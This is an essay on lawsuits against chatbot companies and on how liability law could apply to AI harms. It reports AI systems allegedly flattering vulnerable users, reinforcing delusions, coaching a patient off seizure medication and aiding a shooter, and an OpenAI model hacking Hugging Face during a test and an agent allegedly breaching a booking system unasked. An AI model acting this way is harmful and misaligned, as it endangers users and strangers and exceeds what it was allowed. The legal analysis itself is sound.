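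One of the twelve concerns a murder. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut and then himself, after ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court and his estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the federal suit as a duplicate. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 because the two estates must prove different things. The procedural ruling did not address whether ChatGPT was to blame for either death.

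### The Florida State University suits

A gunman killed two men at Florida State University in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of them, alleges that the accused man discussed his plans with ChatGPT and that it told him a shooting would get more attention if children were among the victims. She claims in her complaint that the chatbot either "failed to connect the dots" or was never properly designed to recognise the threat. A survivor filed another federal suit in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, as Sutton (2026) reports in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

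OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss these cases. In September it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Curley (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October, in a motion against three of the suits, it added that it is not liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one (Field 2026). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and on 25 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the new versions too. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, does not report a ruling. The judge's ruling will probably be the clearest decision so far on whether a chatbot company can be liable for a user's violence against strangers.

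### The suits of October 2026

In October, Tech Justice Law, a litigation group that also helped bring the first Character.AI cases, announced three more suits against OpenAI. One is for the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died by suicide in April 2026. According to the family's account in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), he began reading the Stoics in January, and over three months ChatGPT allegedly led him towards nihilism. On 30 March, 23 days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and nobody alerted his parents. His parents want damages, and limits on children's access to ChatGPT until independent testers have verified that it is safe.

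The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of conversation with ChatGPT gave them psychosis, from which they are recovering. Tech Justice Law (2026) lists claims including product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy and manslaughter, and expects all three suits to join the coordinated cases.

On the same day, 14 October, James Gates sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. North Carolina prosecutors had charged her but dropped the case in April for lack of evidence. A civil suit requires less proof than a criminal case, but Gates may still have to prove there was a plot before he can prove ChatGPT assisted it.

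Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in a court in its own state, but they share lawyers and much of the text of their complaints. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) finds that the complaints mainly accuse OpenAI of deception, alleging that it told parents and the public that ChatGPT was safe while knowing about its dangers. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. The states cite the hacking of Hugging Face by an OpenAI model as well, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of agents. More than a dozen attorneys general had already asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the hack, according to Axios.

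These suits depend less on any single tragedy than the families' suits do, because a state suing over deceptive marketing generally has to prove that the company's statements were misleading, but not that they caused a particular death. The penalties usually go to the state, however, so a victory for Idaho might bring an Idaho family nothing. Courts in nine states, including Florida, which sued in June, will now consider similar claims in parallel and may disagree.

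| Case | Filed | Latest known position | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | October 2024 | Settled in January 2026 | 15 months |
| Raine | August 2025 | Coordinated with 11 other suits in February 2026 | 15 months so far |
| Soelberg estate (federal) | December 2025 | Survived a procedural challenge in April 2026 | 12 months so far |
| Florida State University survivor | August 2026 | Motions to dismiss amended suits over the shooting filed in November 2026 | 3 months so far |
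| Florida | June 2026 | Request for an emergency order filed in September 2026 | 6 months so far |
| Habib, Hill and Works | October 2026 | Expected to join the coordinated cases | 7 weeks so far |
| Eight other states | October 2026 | No ruling reported | 7 weeks so far |

### The social media verdicts

The nearest precedent is the litigation over whether social media apps harm children, which began in 2022 and now involves thousands of claims by families, school districts and states. The first trial in state court opened in Los Angeles in January 2026. TikTok and Snap settled beforehand (Education Week, *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial Over Youth Addiction*, 2026). The jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user and awarded millions of dollars. By June, social media verdicts totaled $375 million (Stan, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco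 moment*, 2026).

On 9 June 2026 the Los Angeles judge refused Meta and YouTube's request to overturn the verdict. Meta expects to win on appeal. In August it settled with the state attorneys general. The verdict is persuasive at best for chatbot cases, because a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts and an appeal court may reverse it. But several of the same lawyers represent the chatbot plaintiffs and are using the same theory, that the company is liable for how it designed the product and not for what anyone said on it.

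### Whether a chatbot is a product

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings in the California cases, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If judges agree that it is not a product, they will dismiss the product liability claims. Some older law supports the company. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a published guide to wild mushrooms, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product.

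Commentators disagree about what Conway decided in *Garcia*. National Law Review says she found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written by defence lawyers, says the question remained open. Both readings are partly right. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its features, but not for claims about its ideas and expression, and she did so on the facts Garcia alleged.

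This distinction is easier to apply to Instagram than to ChatGPT. Endless scrolling works the same way whatever the posts contain. Some features in the ChatGPT complaints are also separate from the content, such as a memory that stores personal details between conversations. But the plaintiffs' main objection is to sycophancy, the model's tendency to flatter and agree with users. This looks like a design choice because OpenAI's training produced it, yet users encounter it only in what the model writes. A judge could reasonably treat it as either design or content under Conway's distinction.

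Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly planned her withdrawal from seizure medicine over about 25 days. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that OpenAI's published rules for its models ban reproducing copyrighted text even if a user asks for it, but give less force to the guidance on medical advice. Wan's parents can therefore point to a safer design that OpenAI had already built for another purpose. OpenAI would presumably reply that a ban on copying text is simple, whereas a ban on discussing prescriptions would also block useful answers, for example to someone who has taken a double dose by mistake.

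Most of the chatbot suits would continue even if courts ruled that chatbots are not products, because the plaintiffs also plead negligence. In October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed the product liability claims in the California social media cases but let the negligence claims proceed (*Social Media Cases*, Los Angeles County Superior Court, 2023), and a plaintiff still won a verdict in 2026. Proving negligence should not be much harder than proving a design defect.

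### Free speech and Section 230

In its free-speech defence, Character argued that courts have long rejected similar suits against films, games and music. FIRE, a free-speech group, supports that view, and its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's analysis "cursory". The criticism has some force, because Conway oddly accepted that Character could assert its users' right to receive speech while leaving open whether the chatbot's output is speech. The settlement means that no appeal court will answer that question in that case. It has come up again in Florida, where Joshi argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026).

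In the social media case, the judge ruled that free speech protects a platform's content but does not rule out liability for harm from its design. Meta had relied on a 2024 Supreme Court decision about platforms' choices over which posts to show, but the judge said that decision did not address design. OpenAI's position looks stronger than Meta's in one respect, because much of the alleged harm in the Florida cases comes from information in the chatbot's answers. If the gunman could have found the same facts in a library, a ruling against OpenAI might raise concerns about liability for libraries too.

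The law has never protected all information, though. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it meant to help criminals. OpenAI has not conceded this, and says that it works to detect harmful intent. The Florida plaintiffs have a better argument, which is that a safe product would have recognised where the conversation was heading and stopped. Requiring a company to stop a conversation does not obviously punish it for expressing an idea.

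Section 230, the law that protects online services from liability for other people's posts, has mattered less than one might expect. Character relied on the First Amendment in Garcia, not on Section 230, and the main rulings against the defence concern social media, so Stan overstates the position in writing that courts have rejected it for chatbots. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge in the Los Angeles case told jurors not to base liability on anything Section 230 protects, and later found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content". New York's highest court drew the line differently in November, when it protected social media companies from claims over the Buffalo shooting. Chatbot companies have a weaker Section 230 defence than the defendants in either case,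 because their own models write the replies.

### Whether a suicide or a crime breaks the chain of causation

Causation is likely to decide more of these cases than the constitutional arguments will. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the causal link between an earlier wrong and the death. Many now make exceptions, for instance when the defendant's conduct was careless because it created a risk of suicide. The Raines and the Habibs need such an exception.

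OpenAI's data help the plaintiffs show that the danger was foreseeable. In 2025 the company estimated that 0.15% of users have conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.35 million people if it has 900 million users. The same figure helps OpenAI dispute that its chatbot caused a particular death. When so many people in crisis use a product, some will die whatever it says, and a family has to persuade a jury that their child would probably have lived otherwise. The Habibs say that police investigators named the conversations as a contributing factor. That is useful evidence if the investigators did say so, but a factor can contribute to a death that would have happened anyway. Causation is simpler in the Wan case, because a medical examiner can measure how much medicine was in her blood and there is no suicide to break the chain of causation.

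Lawsuits over crimes against strangers are harder to win because American law imposes no general duty to protect people from somebody else's violence. In the best-known exception, California's highest court held in 1976 that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI says it did not know what the Florida gunman planned, and he was one of hundreds of millions of users, whereas a therapist has perhaps thirty patients. But the company cannot always claim ignorance. Months before a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, it flagged the alleged gunman's account and did not tell the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

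The duty to warn may also be the wrong question for some of the suits, because it covers people who stand by while someone else does harm. If ChatGPT actively helped with a plan, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI created part of the danger, in which case the ordinary duty of reasonable care would apply. Whether the answers amounted to help depends on details that only a trial is likely to settle. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) similarly concludes that the negligence claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case.

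Plaintiffs who survived face a different obstacle in New York, where product liability requires a physical injury. On that ground, a federal judge there dismissed claims in December 2025 that an online gambling company had designed its app to be addictive. Hill and Works sued in California, where the rules may be more favorable to them. A user in New York with the same psychosis might have no product liability claim.

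### How well existing law has coped

The lawsuits support part of the case for relying on existing law. Families have been able to bring claims under old rules, and neither Judge Conway nor Judge Seeborg dismissed a suit because the technology was new. Five families settled their cases without any AI statute. One reason for defendants to settle is that jurors may favor liability. In a poll reported in The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, 79% of American voters said companies should definitely or probably be liable when people are harmed by following a chatbot's advice.

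The companies have also changed their products, but it is hard to say how much the lawsuits caused this. In the clearest example, Character announced suicide-prevention resources on the day Garcia sued. Before it settled, it also barred under-18s from open-ended chats, but by then lawmakers and journalists were pressing it too. The app had previously allowed romantic conversations with teenagers, according to eWeek's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits*. OpenAI added protections for teenagers and distressed users in the summer of 2025, around the time the Raines sued, but after many press reports of delusions and suicides. It now offers to alert parents when a child discusses self-harm. On 13 February 2026, ten days after the California cases were coordinated, it removed GPT-4o, the model at the centre of most of them, from the consumer app. Critics had long complained that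 GPT-4o was too agreeable, so the timing is weak evidence that the lawsuits caused the removal.

The record is much worse on speed. The social media cases took more than three years to get from the first suits to a verdict, and the appeal is still to come. At that pace the Raines would get a verdict in about 2029, on a model that OpenAI withdrew in 2026. Chatbot plaintiffs may move faster, since their lawyers have already made similar arguments against Meta. A verdict would come too late to affect OpenAI's decision to release GPT-4o, but it would still matter for compensation and for features that later models share, such as memory and a human-like manner.

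Settlements are quicker than trials, but they set no precedent. A company cannot learn from Garcia how much care a court would demand with teenage users, because the judge never decided what reasonable care required and the settlement terms are secret. Each new group of families therefore has to argue from the beginning about whether a chatbot is a product, whether its output is protected speech, and whether it caused the harm. One verdict upheld on appeal would give the industry more guidance than a dozen settlements, though a grieving parent may understandably prefer to settle.

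These cases should also be among the easiest for existing law to handle, because the injuries are severe, the families know whom to sue, and there is usually a written record of the conversation. They therefore probably make the law look better at handling everyday AI harms in general than it is.

Mathias Habib died three months after Character agreed to settle and more than six months after OpenAI added its protections for teenagers. If his parents' account is right, five settled cases and more than a dozen pending ones were not enough to make OpenAI alert anyone when their 15-year-old son asked about suicide.

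## Which party should pay, and whether fault should matter

In the Florida State University suits, OpenAI argues that it should not have to pay for a crime somebody else committed. The law can make more than one party pay for the same injury, so the dispute is over whether the company that supplied the tool should pay in addition to the gunman. If it should, a court or legislature must decide whether it pays only when it was careless or whenever its model causes harm.

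### When a user misuses a model

Lawyers and economists often start by looking for the "least cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea around 1970. If that party has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to take the precaution, and society gets the same safety for less money.

Which party could most easily have prevented a harm depends on the harm. Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to write letters to pensioners from a fake bank. He could have refrained, which would have sacrificed nothing worth protecting. The developer could prevent the fraud only by blocking letters that look like a bank's, which would also inconvenience people who work for banks. The stroke victim, by contrast, could have protected herself only by knowing more about blood thinners than the chatbot seemed to, whereas the developer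 needed only a filter.

Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, thinks that developers of general-purpose models should not be liable for what other people do with them. In June 2024, while opposing SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI, he compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor companies pay for every harmful use, he argued, they would close or sell only motors too weak to be useful, and the public would lose products like dialysis machines. Ng wants the law to regulate the finished application instead. According to Myrow, in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*, he also objected that developers would find it almost impossible to know what the bill required.

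The analogy is partly right, because nobody can list in advance everything that people will do with a general-purpose model. But once a motor leaves the factory, its maker cannot see what it drives or stop it. A company that runs a model on its own servers receives every request, and it can train the model to refuse some of them, close accounts and fix a weakness for all users at once. It is more like a firm that rents out motors, monitors them and can switch them off. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the view that developers should owe nothing for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible", although he opposes most proposals for stricter liability.

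Ng's comparison fits open-weight models better. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can run and alter a copy. The developer then can't see what users ask the model, and a skilled user can remove its refusals. One could conclude that the law should require less of the developer after release, or that it should require more before release, while the developer can still act.

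To protect developers, Andreessen Horowitz proposes a rebuttable presumption that users are liable for what they prompt a model to produce. Courts would set this presumption aside only if responsibility clearly lay with the developer, such as when it deliberately designed a product to do wrong. Developers could get many weak suits dismissed before the expensive exchange of evidence, which would most help start-ups without lawyers on staff. Developers could also keep publishing open-weight models with less fear of liability for what strangers do with them.

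The usual argument for making developers pay for misuse is that only they can change the model. The firm concedes that users cannot rewrite a model's weights, redesign its interface or alter the terms of service, but argues that developers who must pay for misuse will overreact. For example, an app might refuse illegal requests but sometimes give in after repeated manipulative prompts. To bring that risk close to zero, the company might force everyone to use fixed prompts or refuse whole subjects, which would make the product much worse for honest users.

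This is a good objection to making developers pay for all misuse, but not to making them pay when they ignored an easy fix. If the manipulation always relies on the same trick, the developer may have known about it for months when an engineer could have blocked it in a week. Of the parties a court can reach, that developer could probably have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, yet the presumption might protect it because it did not design the app to do wrong. Lawmakers would also need to write an exception for people like the stroke victim. a16z has wrongdoers in mind, but a presumption about prompted outputs could also cover her, since she prompted the answer that injured her.

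The cheapest avoider is also not always worth suing. A fraudster is the cheapest avoider of his own fraud, but the threat of damages will not change his behaviour if he is anonymous, abroad or penniless. It then makes sense to look for the cheapest avoider among the parties who do respond to lawsuits. The law sometimes does this already. For example, a landlord who ignored a broken lock may have to pay a tenant whom an intruder attacked. But judges limit this kind of liability. Ramakrishnan notes that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers hold a driving licence. Congress went much further for guns in 2005, when it protected manufacturers and dealers from most suits over crimes committed with their products.

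### Hacking as a hard case

Hacking makes the cheapest avoider hard to identify, because thieves and defenders use the same skills. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. A court would be very unlikely to hold the developer liable for teaching programming well. At the other extreme, a model might carry out the whole break-in for an anonymous customer. Between these cases, a request to find the flaw in a piece of code could come from its owner or a thief, and the developer can rarely tell which from the request alone.

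Refusing all such requests would hurt defenders, who need the answers. Checking the identity of customers who want a model to attack live systems, and watching for accounts that move from one stranger's network to the next, would be much less burdensome. A sensible rule would expect a developer to take these precautions, but would not make it pay merely because a thief got past them. The hacked company may also have been able to prevent the harm easily, for example if it ignored a published flaw in its software for six months.

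An AI system can also hack without any user asking it to, as OpenAI's model did when it broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so it would be responsible even under a presumption that users are liable. It was also the cheapest avoider, since it chose the test and built the sandbox. It is harder to say which kind of claim fits, because product liability applies to sellers and OpenAI was testing the model in-house. Negligence covers risky conduct whether or not the company has sold anything, which Ramakrishnan considers a major advantage. It can apply to in-house tests, stolen model weights and many free releases.

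The Australian gym booking falls between these cases because the user asked for a place in a class, not for the alleged hack. A strong presumption against users would hold this user responsible for a crime they neither wanted nor had much reason to expect, even though the developer or deployer decided what the agent could do on its own.

Whichever rule applies, it can only help victims who know what happened to them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that companies may leave AI incidents unreported. It cites two that became public after the Hugging Face incident, involving RubyGems in May 2026 and an Australian government health portal in June.

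### What changes when fault matters

Suppose a developer wants to launch an AI agent that has a 10% chance of causing $50 million of harm to strangers. A precaution costing $2 million would cut the chance to 4%. Before paying any damages, the developer would earn $3.5 million without the precaution and $1.5 million with it.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $50m harm | 10% | 4% |
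| Expected harm | $5m | $2m |
| Profit before damages | $3.5m | $1.5m |
| Profit minus expected harm | −$1.5m | −$0.5m |

The precaution costs $2 million and prevents $3 million of expected harm, so leaving it out is negligent. American courts often express this comparison with a formula Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under a negligence rule, a developer who leaves out the precaution expects to pay $5 million and lose money overall. A developer who takes it owes victims nothing if the harm still occurs, because it was careful. That developer launches and keeps $1.5 million, and the victims bear the remaining $2 million of expected harm.

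Under strict liability, the developer would still prefer to take the precaution, since that would cut its expected loss from $1.5 million to $0.5 million. But it would lose money either way, so it does not launch. Both rules therefore give the developer enough reason to be careful, but only strict liability makes it consider whether a careful launch is worth the remaining risk.

If only the developer benefits from the agent, stopping the launch is right. The developer would gain $1.5 million by imposing $2 million of expected harm on other people, leaving society $0.5 million worse off. But if other people gain $0.8 million from the agent, the launch would leave society $0.3 million better off, and strict liability wrongly prevents it, as it does whenever other people's gains exceed $0.5 million.

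However, this assumes that the developer cannot charge for those gains. If its customers value the agent at $0.8 million more than they pay, it could raise prices to collect an extra $0.6 million and launch profitably even under strict liability. The mistake occurs only if the benefits go to people who pay nothing, such as users of a free version, or if the developer has no practical way to charge customers more. So much of the disagreement over strict liability is about how much of AI's benefit developers can collect.

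Fairness is a separate question from these sums. Under negligence, strangers bear an uncompensated 4% risk of a $50 million loss so that a careful company can profit. Some people find this unfair even when the launch benefits society. Others reply that everyone accepts uncompensated risks from careful drivers and benefits from roads in return. That reply seems weaker when the people at risk get little from the product.

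### Weil's case for strict liability and Ramakrishnan's for negligence

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, written while SB 1047 was pending, Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He wants judges to treat building powerful systems that nobody fully understands as an abnormally dangerous activity too.

Weil's main reason is that good practice may not prevent serious harm. Suppose a developer does all the usual training and testing, but somebody defeats the released model's safeguards and uses it to run a huge internet scam. He expects that the developer would not be liable for negligence, probably even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. This may be too pessimistic, since a jury could treat that knowledge as strong evidence of carelessness. But he is persuasive on the broader point that courts in negligence cases rarely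 consider whether a company should have released the model at all.

Weil does not expect strict liability to slow useful AI much. If the benefits exceed the risks, he argues, developers and their customers should be willing to cover the cost through higher prices. In the example above, that amounts to assuming that the developer can charge for most of the gains.

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, disputes that assumption. General-purpose models help people in many ways, and he doubts that developers collect anything close to the full value of that help. He is less worried about cancelled launches than about how liability would change a product's behavior. For example, a developer might have to decide how freely its model should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most people who ask want to avoid an accident, but a few may use the answer to hurt themselves. If the developer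 pays for every injury and earns almost nothing from each helpful answer, it will make the model refuse far too often. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the answer was unjustified.

Weil has suggested that governments should subsidise AI development that benefits outsiders, instead of relaxing liability. A subsidy of $0.6 million would allow the launch in the example to go ahead. But Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy gives the developer no reason to let the model answer the medicine question, because the developer gets the money either way. Legislators would have to subsidise each kind of useful answer separately, which no government could manage. This is probably his strongest argument, although competition limits the problem, since people can switch from a chatbot that refuses too much to one that doesn't.

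A narrower form of strict liability would cover only dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan objects that it is unclear which abilities should count. A model might be able to run a long attack on power companies, find flaws in sophisticated code or find flaws in simple code. These abilities differ in how much harm they are likely to cause, and he thinks negligence weighs that difference more openly than a fixed list of dangerous abilities would. But legislatures often draw rough lines, such as speed limits, and accept that some cases near the line will look arbitrary. His objection is stronger if judges draw the line, because they have no obvious authority to choose a cutoff.

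Ramakrishnan also thinks negligence works better when a developer could not pay for the harm it might cause. He gives the example of a company with $5 billion in assets that might cause $200 billion of damage. It can choose between three safety programmes:

- For $10 million, it can cut the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%.
- For $50 million, it can cut the chance to 0.5%.
- For $200 million, it can cut the chance to 0.1%.

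For society's sake, the company should spend $200 million on the best programme, which would prevent $1.8 billion more expected harm than the cheapest. But the company can lose only $5 billion, so under strict liability its expected total cost is $60 million with the cheapest programme, $75 million with the middle one and $205 million with the best one. It therefore buys the cheapest.

Negligence can improve on this. If courts accept the $50 million programme as reasonable care, a company that buys it owes nothing after a disaster, so its total cost is $50 million, less than the $60 million it expects to pay with the cheapest programme. But if courts require the $200 million programme, the company does better to buy the cheapest one and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence would give the company a significant incentive to adopt both of the better programmes, but on his own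 figures the incentive is large enough only for the $50 million one. Weil would address the same problem by adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company was running an uninsurable risk.

Neither of them thinks existing negligence law is enough. Ramakrishnan identifies two gaps. The first is that the law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so a customer defrauded by a badly built AI sales agent may have no claim. He would have courts recognise a duty not to carelessly release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. The second gap is the cost of proving carelessness. If a chatbot encourages a child's suicide, he would let the family reach a jury without further evidence of what the company did wrong. In a stronger version, the company would have to prove that it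 had been careful.

With both changes, Ramakrishnan's rule would often lead to the same result as Weil's. Victims of the phishing agent in Weil's earlier example could sue over their losses and get to a jury without identifying the precaution the developer failed to take. The main difference is that a developer could still win by proving it had taken every reasonable step, which is no defense under strict liability.

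Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers, since their own research can become evidence for a plaintiff. He therefore thinks regulation is urgently needed under any liability rule. The problem should be smaller under strict liability, because a company that must pay regardless of what it knew gains less by remaining ignorant. It would still have some reason to avoid creating records that could be used against it if juries could award punitive damages.

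Strict liability looks best when a model acts without a user's instructions, the victims are strangers, and the developer gets most of the benefit. The Hugging Face incident has all three features because OpenAI ran the test for its own purposes and another company suffered the intrusion. Negligence looks better when a model answers questions from the public, because the benefits are spread widely and refusing to answer also harms people. One rule for all AI harms would probably be too harsh for medical advice or too lenient for escaped agents.

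### Proposals that limit liability

Some lawmakers want developers to pay less than they might under negligence. The Illinois bill *SB3444* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. In return, the developer would have to publish a transparency report and a safety protocol describing how it tests for critical risks and reduces them. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

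Under a rule like this, the developer in the example above could leave out the $2 million precaution, publish its documents, keep $3.5 million and pay nothing, unless a court found the omission reckless. The public would bear $5 million of expected harm instead of $2 million. Publication lets outsiders criticise a weak protocol, but a developer doesn't need immunity from negligence claims to publish one, and California and New York have required safety disclosures without granting it. The bill went to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 4 February 2026, the day its sponsor filed it, and there is no sign that it became law.

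Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked in the Trump White House in 2025, has proposed a safe harbour with a stronger condition than publishing a document, since somebody outside the company would have to approve its practices. Private bodies, licensed and overseen by government, would certify developers who chose to join, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims over misuse by their customers. The scheme would also give companies the clarity that Ng wants. However, certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient, and victims of misuse would then have lost their claims in exchange for very little. A separate draft statute by Ball would create uniform national rules for developers but preserve state common law, so Ball does not always pair national standards with immunity.

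In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, a federal safe harbour for AI developers. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports that the bill would protect developers from lawsuits if they disclosed their training data and evaluation methods, while doctors, lawyers and engineers would remain subject to ordinary malpractice standards. That allocation makes sense if a doctor can check the model's advice, but much less sense if a patient is using the model alone at home. The bill was meant to take effect on 1 December 2025, but Congress did not pass it.

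Other organisations think that immunity would undermine the rest of any safety regime. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a blueprint that would keep liability for severe harms and offer no blanket safe harbour. The institute thinks this principle would attach consequences to the blueprint's other duties, but somebody still has to turn it into a workable standard.

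### Proposals based on reasonable care or defects

SB 1047 was the best-known attempt to write a duty of care for frontier AI into statute. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required their developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. California's attorney general could have sued them. Elon Musk supported the bill, and Nancy Pelosi called it well-intentioned but ill-informed, according to Myrow.

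Anthropic asked the state to focus on companies that had caused actual catastrophes and to drop most enforcement before harm occurred. It accepted that a developer should share liability if its safety protocol fell short of best practice and this contributed materially to the catastrophe. Weil objected that nobody can sue after an extinction, and that best practice in an immature field may be inadequate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. The state bills that followed, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, left out the vetoed bill's provisions on developers' liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

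The federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further for ordinary victims. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which criticises the bill, explains that it would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable if a failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. That would settle whether a chatbot is a product. For design defects, however, the text on congress.wiki generally keeps the requirement of a reasonable alternative design, so the standard is close to negligence.

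It is less clear whether the AI LEAD Act would help a company in Hugging Face's position. The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a deployer broadly enough to include a developer who uses its own system commercially. But the design-defect clause depends on a sale or distribution, and an in-house test may involve neither. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* says that victims and the federal and state attorneys general could sue, and that courts could award civil penalties and issue injunctions. The bill went to the Judiciary Committee and has not become law.

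Senate leaders were also discussing a duty of care in September 2026. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, the commerce secretary could demand evidence that developers were taking reasonable steps and send government auditors. The proposal borrows its standard from negligence law but would let an official enforce it before anyone is injured. Reuters could not determine which steps would count as reasonable, and President Trump suggested the government already had enough powers.

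The European Union has gone furthest in actual law. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules. The directive covers software and does not require victims to prove carelessness. They must still prove that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is likely to be right.

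The directive is still narrower than Weil's strict liability. A developer can usually defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, which might excuse a new kind of misbehaviour by an AI agent. Only individuals can claim, not companies such as Hugging Face, and they cannot claim for purely financial losses. A European with the stroke victim's injuries would be in a much stronger position than she is in America, but might still have to show that the defect lay in the chatbot and not merely in the information it gave, because the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product.

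The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, has written a product liability bill for American states. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* declares frontier models to be products and their developers to be manufacturers, and it treats a harmful output as coming from the product. The bill does not require a minimum amount of harm. It covers models that can work across at least two kinds of thinking, such as language and planning, and that could cause death, serious injury, severe psychological harm or major disruption to infrastructure if they operated without meaningful human control.

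The institute takes a middle course on misuse. A court would consider whether the developer's safeguards were reasonably robust against foreseeable attempts to defeat them, so a thief's success would not by itself prove a defect. It would also consider testing, security and whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time. If the developer failed to keep the required records for six years, the court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. Following normal industry practice would not be a complete defence.

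The institute's bill is harsh on developers when others change their models. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and thinks the developer should not normally pay for the university's mistake. Under the bill, routine retraining would not release the developer from liability. The developer would have to prove that the university had changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this change caused the injury.

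The patient would still need to show that the model was defective. If it was, both organisations could be jointly and severally liable, so the patient could collect the whole award from either. Suppose the award is $10 million and the university is 80% responsible but cannot pay. The developer would owe the patient $10 million under joint and several liability, but only $2 million under the separate shares that Andreessen Horowitz prefers. According to a one-page summary by the Future of Life Institute (2026), developers could not use contracts to pass their liability on to smaller companies.

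### Proposals for strict liability

The institute's other bill comes closest to the dynamite rule. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, declares the development, training and release of frontier models to be an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would be strictly liable if a model caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness for at least 500 people;
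- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

The ARCH Act covers developers who have conducted a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations and have a model capable of that much harm. The threshold is in square brackets so that states can change it. The act would not cover a company that built an equally dangerous model with less computing, though the product bill would.

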